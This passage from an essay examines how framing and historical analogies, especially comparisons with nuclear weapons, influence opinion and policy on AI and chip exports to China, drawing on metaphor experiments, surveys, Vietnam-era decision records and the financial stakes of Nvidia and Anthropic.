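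An exchange of warnings, like the one Daley imagines, would be easier to agree on because neither country would have to stop building. There is a nuclear precedent in a 1988 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range missile, so that neither would mistake a test for an attack. The agreement did not limit weapons, and when Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would keep sending the notices.

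## What experiments and history show about framing

People who compare AI with bombs, reactors or arms treaties usually hope to change someone's mind. Whether they succeed doesn't depend only on whether the comparison is sound, so the logic of the nuclear analogies doesn't show how much they matter in practice. Psychologists have tested the effect of other comparisons in experiments, and historians have looked for it in records of past decisions.

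### An invented crisis

In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich asked political science students what the United States should do about an invented crisis in which an aggressive dictatorship threatened a small democracy. He kept the basic facts the same but varied incidental details to bring either World War II or the Vietnam War to mind. In the World War II version, refugees fled in boxcars and officials gave their briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. In the Vietnam version, refugees fled in small boats and the briefing took place in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the secretary of state during much of that war.

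Students who read the Second World War version recommended more forceful intervention. They did not rate the crisis as more similar to that war than the other students did, so they were probably unaware of the effect. Details such as boxcars and the name of a hall have no bearing on whether an intervention would succeed. Calling an AI programme a new Manhattan Project could work the same way, since the name suggests wartime urgency whether or not the situation resembles a war.

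### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known experiments on metaphor and policy are about crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an invented city, Addison. Half the students read a version that described crime as a wild beast preying on the city, and the other half read one that described it as a virus infecting the city, with the same crime statistics in both.

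Asked what Addison should do, 74 percent of the beast group emphasised enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56 percent of the virus group. The rest favoured finding the causes or social reform. Only 3 percent of the students named the metaphor as the most influential part of the report, while most named the statistics.

In a second experiment, with 253 people, the reports differed only in the word "beast" or "virus", and the gap was nearly the same, at 71 percent for "beast" and 54 percent for "virus". The word had no effect when people thought of a synonym for it before reading a report without the metaphor.

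The metaphor's position also seemed to matter. When it was in the first sentence, 40 percent of the beast group and 22 percent of the virus group chose to look further into the police or prisons. When it was in the last sentence, the figures were 31 and 36 percent, no real difference. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor shapes how people interpret the information that follows it. If they are right, a nuclear comparison would have the most influence at the start of a debate, before the audience has heard anything about chips. But each experiment had fewer than 200 people, so the contrast is only suggestive.

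### The failed replication

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers ran four similar experiments in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014) and found no effect of the metaphor in any of them. They added a neutral version that called crime a "problem". In half of the texts, they replaced phrases such as "defense systems have weakened", which might have reinforced the metaphor.

The first three experiments had about 250 people each, too few to rule out a small effect. The fourth had 1,026. In that experiment, 53 percent of the people who read a text describing crime as a beast ranked an enforcement measure first, compared with 55 percent for the virus version and 56 percent for the neutral one. Two of the earlier experiments recorded people's preferences both before and after reading, and they showed that reading about rising crime pushed people towards enforcement whichever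 word the text used.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that people had come to understand one of the five answers differently. The answer combined neighbourhood watch programmes with community outreach. In 2011, people had rated it 59 on a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), so the researchers counted it as enforcement. In 2014, a new sample rated it 37. Once Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted it as reform, they found the metaphor effect in the data from the fourth experiment too.

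Changing how answers are counted after a disappointing result makes it easier to find the effect one hopes for, even with new ratings to justify the change. Their new experiment is better evidence because it avoided this problem by offering only two answers, more street patrols or education reform. They analysed responses from 521 people and again found an effect.

A small German replication was inconclusive. Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, tested 115 students and graduates. Those who read about crime described as a beast proposed enforcement more often, but the result barely reached statistical significance, on a test that looked only for a difference in the predicted direction. It disappeared when the researchers included answers that gave both approaches equal weight, as the original study had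 done.

A single metaphor can probably shift opinion, but the size of the shift depends on the wording, and the effect easily disappears. Earlier versions of the experiment with five answers produced effect sizes of 0.15 and 0.17, or a gap of about 15 percentage points between the groups when opinion is evenly divided. The failed replication suggests that the usual effect is smaller.

These numbers don't apply directly to AI. Most people have thought about crime before, but few have a settled view on chip exports, so a comparison might influence their opinion on chips more. On the other hand, the volunteers read one metaphor and no reply, while people who follow the chip dispute hear both Amodei's warhead comparison and Huang's point about a billion graphics cards. Hearing both might weaken the effect of either.

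### Experiments on AI

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested arguments about an AI arms race in a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. They told all respondents that the United States and China were investing billions in military and surveillance AI. Some then read one of three short articles, assigned at random. The first was about why America should invest heavily to stay ahead, the second was about the dangers of an arms race, and the third was about a common humanity. The researchers then asked separately about investing more in military AI and about cooperating with China.

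Many people agreed with both policies and saw no conflict between them. The articles mostly made little difference, except that the warning about an arms race reduced support for military investment. That result matters for the nuclear comparison because politicians often use the phrase "arms race" to argue for more spending.

In three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed participants headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms, which remained the greater concern. At least in the short run, these results count against the fear among critics of the 2023 extinction statement that such warnings would distract the public from harms such as bias and misinformation.

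Neither experiment isolated the effect of the nuclear comparison. To do that, researchers would have to give people the same article about, say, chip exports, but include a comparison to warheads, uranium or reactors in only some copies. They would also need to ask about a specific policy with a stated cost, because a headline can make people more worried without changing what they want the government to do.

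### Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu

Experiments can't show whether a president with weeks of briefings and a great deal at stake is as easy to influence as a student with a one-page report. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong examined a real decision, the United States' entry into the Vietnam War in 1965.

President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers drew on three earlier events when deciding whether to fight in Vietnam. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France had let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and he soon wanted more. In Korea in 1950, the United States had sent troops and saved the South from a communist invasion. At Dien Bien Phu in 1954, Vietnamese forces had defeated a French garrison and ended French rule. Munich and Korea were arguments for fighting, and Dien Bien Phu was an argument for staying out.

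Khong read records of private meetings and interviewed former officials, and found that officials also used the Munich and Korea analogies with each other, when there was no public to persuade. This was part of his answer to the objection that they had already decided to fight for other reasons and used the analogies to sell the decision.

Khong also asked whether an analogy could explain the details of the government's choice. The wish to contain communism can explain why Johnson intervened in Vietnam, but it is consistent with several ways of intervening. Johnson sent large numbers of ground troops and gradually increased the bombing of North Vietnam, but he did not invade the North. Khong argues that Korea explains this combination. American troops had saved South Korea, but when they advanced towards the Chinese border, China entered the war. Officials concluded that they should intervene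 without provoking China.

This is a better test than asking whether officials sounded sincere, though it isn't conclusive. Officials could have feared China without remembering Korea, since China bordered North Vietnam and had tested a nuclear bomb in October 1964. People also rehearse justifications in private, especially when they need to persuade colleagues.

### Likenesses and differences

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught history to officials at Harvard, advised policymakers in *Thinking in Time* (1986) to start by separating what they knew about the present from what was unclear and what they were presuming. Policymakers should then write down how the present situation was like the past event that had come to mind, and how it was different.

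One of Neustadt and May's cases is the swine flu scare of 1976. After a soldier in New Jersey died of a new strain, officials remembered the 1918 pandemic, and President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million people received the vaccine. The pandemic never came, and the government stopped the programme after some recipients developed a rare form of paralysis. During the planning, Russell Alexander, a public-health professor, had asked what new evidence would justify stockpiling the vaccine instead of using it straight away. Neustadt and May thought officials should ask that kind of question about any presumption they relied on.

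The Vietnam records show that listing the differences between two cases isn't enough to stop people from comparing them. In October 1964 George Ball, the under secretary of state, who disliked the analogy with the Korean War, wrote a long memo that included several differences between South Vietnam and South Korea. South Korea had a stable government and the backing of the United Nations, and it had faced an open invasion. Ball's colleagues kept using the analogy anyway. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, also looked carefully at the analogy he disliked. When Ball compared the American war to the French defeat in Vietnam, Bundy wrote a memo on how America's position in 1965 differed from France's in 1954.

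The same habit is easy to find in arguments about AI. Huang immediately answered the comparison between chips and uranium but was much less critical of his own comparison with telecoms, despite its problems. A list of differences is most useful when someone who opposes the analogy's conclusion helps write it.

### Fifty-five comparisons

Nuclear weapons are one of many things people compare with AI. In *AI is like…* (2023), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies and the issues each one brings to policymakers' attention. The analogies variously describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what it can do or what effects it may have. Hatz, drawing on Maas, mentions comparisons as different as the invention of fire and first contact with aliens.

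The table gives some common comparisons and the policies that people tend to draw from them.

| AI compared with | What the comparison brings to mind | Policies it tends to suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Uses across the whole economy | Wide adoption and training for workers |
| A black box | Decisions that nobody can explain | Disclosure and a right to an explanation |
| A new drug | Side effects that only testing can reveal | Trials and approval before release |
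| Climate change | Harm that crosses borders | A scientific panel and shared targets |
| An arms race | A rival who is catching up | More spending, or a treaty to limit it |
| Nuclear weapons | Catastrophe, and the spread of the means to cause it | Export controls, inspections or a state crash programme |

The policies in the last two rows conflict because people can agree on the comparison and still disagree about which part of the history to repeat. Comparing AI with a drug is more specific because it points to one kind of institution, and most people know roughly what that institution does.

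Specific comparisons may also be more popular. In May 2026 the advocacy group ARI (2026) asked 750 Republican voters how the government should approach risky AI systems. Half preferred a safety review like the Food and Drug Administration's review of new medicines, and 41 percent preferred a statement that the government must approve AI systems as safe and secure before release. The two policies are hard to tell apart. However, all the voters saw both statements together, and "review" may have sounded milder than "must approve", so we can't conclude that the comparison itself made the first one more popular.

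### How pollsters set up the choice

The wording of a question can matter as much as a metaphor, because it determines what respondents have to give up. The Ronald Reagan Institute's annual defence survey asked about chip exports in 2026, and its results came out on 3 December, the day Huang testified in the Senate.

According to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026), 64 percent of respondents said chip trade policy should prioritise preventing China from gaining a military advantage in AI, while 24 percent preferred to let American companies sell their technology abroad. On a second question, 57 percent favoured strictly limiting sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and 36 percent opposed it.

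In the Indian news agency's paraphrase, the first question sets national security against companies' freedom to sell. Amodei and Jenkins see the choice in roughly this way. But Huang argues that the sales also serve American security, and neither answer would have clearly fit the view of a respondent who agreed with him. If the pollsters had asked whether China should depend on American chips or be pushed to develop its own, they might have found much more support for sales.

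The second question names a policy without contrasting it with anything, and the restrictive answer led by 21 points instead of 40. The difference between the leads doesn't measure the effect of wording, because the questions are about different things. Someone can put security first and still think strict limits are a poor way to protect it.

Senator Jim Banks, the sponsor of the Senate's AI OVERWATCH Act, treated a general preference as support for a particular restriction. At the forum where the institute presented the survey, he said that more than 60 percent of Americans opposed sending the highest-end chips to China. According to IANS, a majority took his side on both questions, but it passed 60 percent only on the broader one about priorities, not on the one about the most advanced chips.

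Pollsters can describe a policy's drawbacks and see whether people still support it. The Reagan Foundation's *2026 Reagan National Defense Survey* (2026) did this for military spending, and a majority still wanted more of it after hearing how it compared with other federal priorities. A similar question on chips could mention lost sales and the possible boost to Huawei. Testing the wording properly would require giving different versions to random groups, which would be fairly easy for this survey. The Reagan Foundation's *2025 National Defense Survey* (2025) put most questions to only half of its 2,507 adult respondents.

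Respondents sometimes reject a frame when a survey lets them. In a May 2026 survey of 1,000 Americans by the think tank American Compass, 54 percent said winning the AI race was very or somewhat important. But only 39 percent of Democrats and 31 percent of Generation Z agreed, and both groups were more likely to choose "AI is not a race" than to call winning a top priority. Without that option, some of the people who chose it might have given a moderate answer, and the pollsters would have counted them as accepting that there was a race.

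People can accept an alarming description of AI and still disagree about what to do. A Politico poll in September found that 63 percent of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and risk falling behind other countries.

Views on China are just as hard to reduce to one frame. *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura, 2026) reported in September that more than half of Americans supported cooperation and engagement with China. Unless opinion changed sharply before the Reagan survey in November, some people wanted both engagement and strict limits on chips. Those positions are consistent. The United States negotiated treaties with the Soviet Union for decades while restricting what American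 companies could sell there.

### Which came first, the analogy or the position?

People may choose an analogy because it suits a position they already hold. Those who generally favour military intervention tend to prefer comparisons with the Second World War to comparisons with Vietnam, but this correlation doesn't show whether the analogy or the position came first. Andrew Taylor and John Rourke concluded from Congress's January 1991 debate on the Gulf War that members mostly used history to justify choices based on party and ideology. Their finding is compatible with Khong's, since a member of Congress speaking for the record has more reason to use history for show than an adviser in a closed meeting.

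Amodei's comparison with North Korea almost certainly didn't produce his view on chips. He had published an essay in favour of export controls in January 2025, a year before Davos, and its argument did not depend on the comparison. By Khong's test, the comparison doesn't explain the AI OVERWATCH Act either, since the act's review procedure comes from the law on conventional arms.

The nuclear analogy probably influenced OpenAI's 2023 proposal for an international agency, because the proposal's details resemble the work of the IAEA. Altman's later borrowings from aviation and finance suggest that a different analogy would probably have led to a different proposal. The nuclear comparison may therefore have influenced how institutions are designed more than whether people support regulation.

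### What Nvidia and Anthropic stand to gain

People may also choose an analogy out of financial interest. Nvidia earned about $17 billion in China in its financial year to January 2025, 13 percent of its revenue, so Huang has a lot to lose if people think of chips as weapons. Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* points out that he can sell more chips if there are fewer restrictions on AI.

Anthropic's interests are less direct. Chinese companies sell cheaper models and publish the weights of some of their models, so a shortage of chips in China weakens Anthropic's competitors. It may also leave more chips for American buyers, including Anthropic. Warnings about dangerous models can make a company's products seem more powerful and increase demand for security tools built on those products. Strict safety rules are easier for a large company to follow than for a new one.

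Huang has made a version of this accusation. In September he told a Goldman Sachs conference that there was so much talk about cybersecurity because the industry was about to launch products, and asked "what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" That same week an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned that AI could soon destroy humanity. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed this and that it was "not a marketing stunt". His resignation makes a marketing motive less likely in his case, but it doesn't show what his former employers believe or whether they are right.

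Both companies have also acted against these interests or been hurt by their positions. Anthropic stopped selling to Chinese-controlled companies in 2025, which it said cost it several hundred million dollars. Its warnings about its own models also made the June export order easier to justify. Nvidia is an investor in Anthropic, so it would gain if warnings about AI really did sell Anthropic's products. Erik Gordon, a business professor quoted by Axios, thought Huang was "talking his own book" but was also a genuine techno-optimist. People can sincerely hold beliefs that are profitable for their company, and may have joined it because of those beliefs.

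Having a financial stake in a claim does not make the claim false. Huang says that selling chips to China helps American security on balance, and Amodei says that the sales harm it. Both have a financial stake, so if a stake made a claim false, both would be wrong and the sales would have to make no net difference to security, which is unlikely. People with no stake in either company can also make the same arguments, as Jenkins did.

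A speaker's interest in a claim affects how much evidence their making it provides. Huang would probably defend the sales whether or not they were safe, so his confidence is weak evidence that they are. His concession to senators that smugglers were getting Nvidia's chips into China is stronger evidence of smuggling, because it hurt his case. Similarly, Anthropic's account of what its unreleased models can do deserves more caution than its argument about what would follow if the account were true.

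Outsiders can check some of the claims on both sides, as Epoch AI did with Huawei's output and the British government did with the most capable models. It is harder to check how long Chinese developers would stay with Nvidia if they had the choice, or how the Chinese government would use a much stronger model. A vivid comparison can most easily take the place of evidence on those questions, and that is where a listener has the most reason to ask who chose it.
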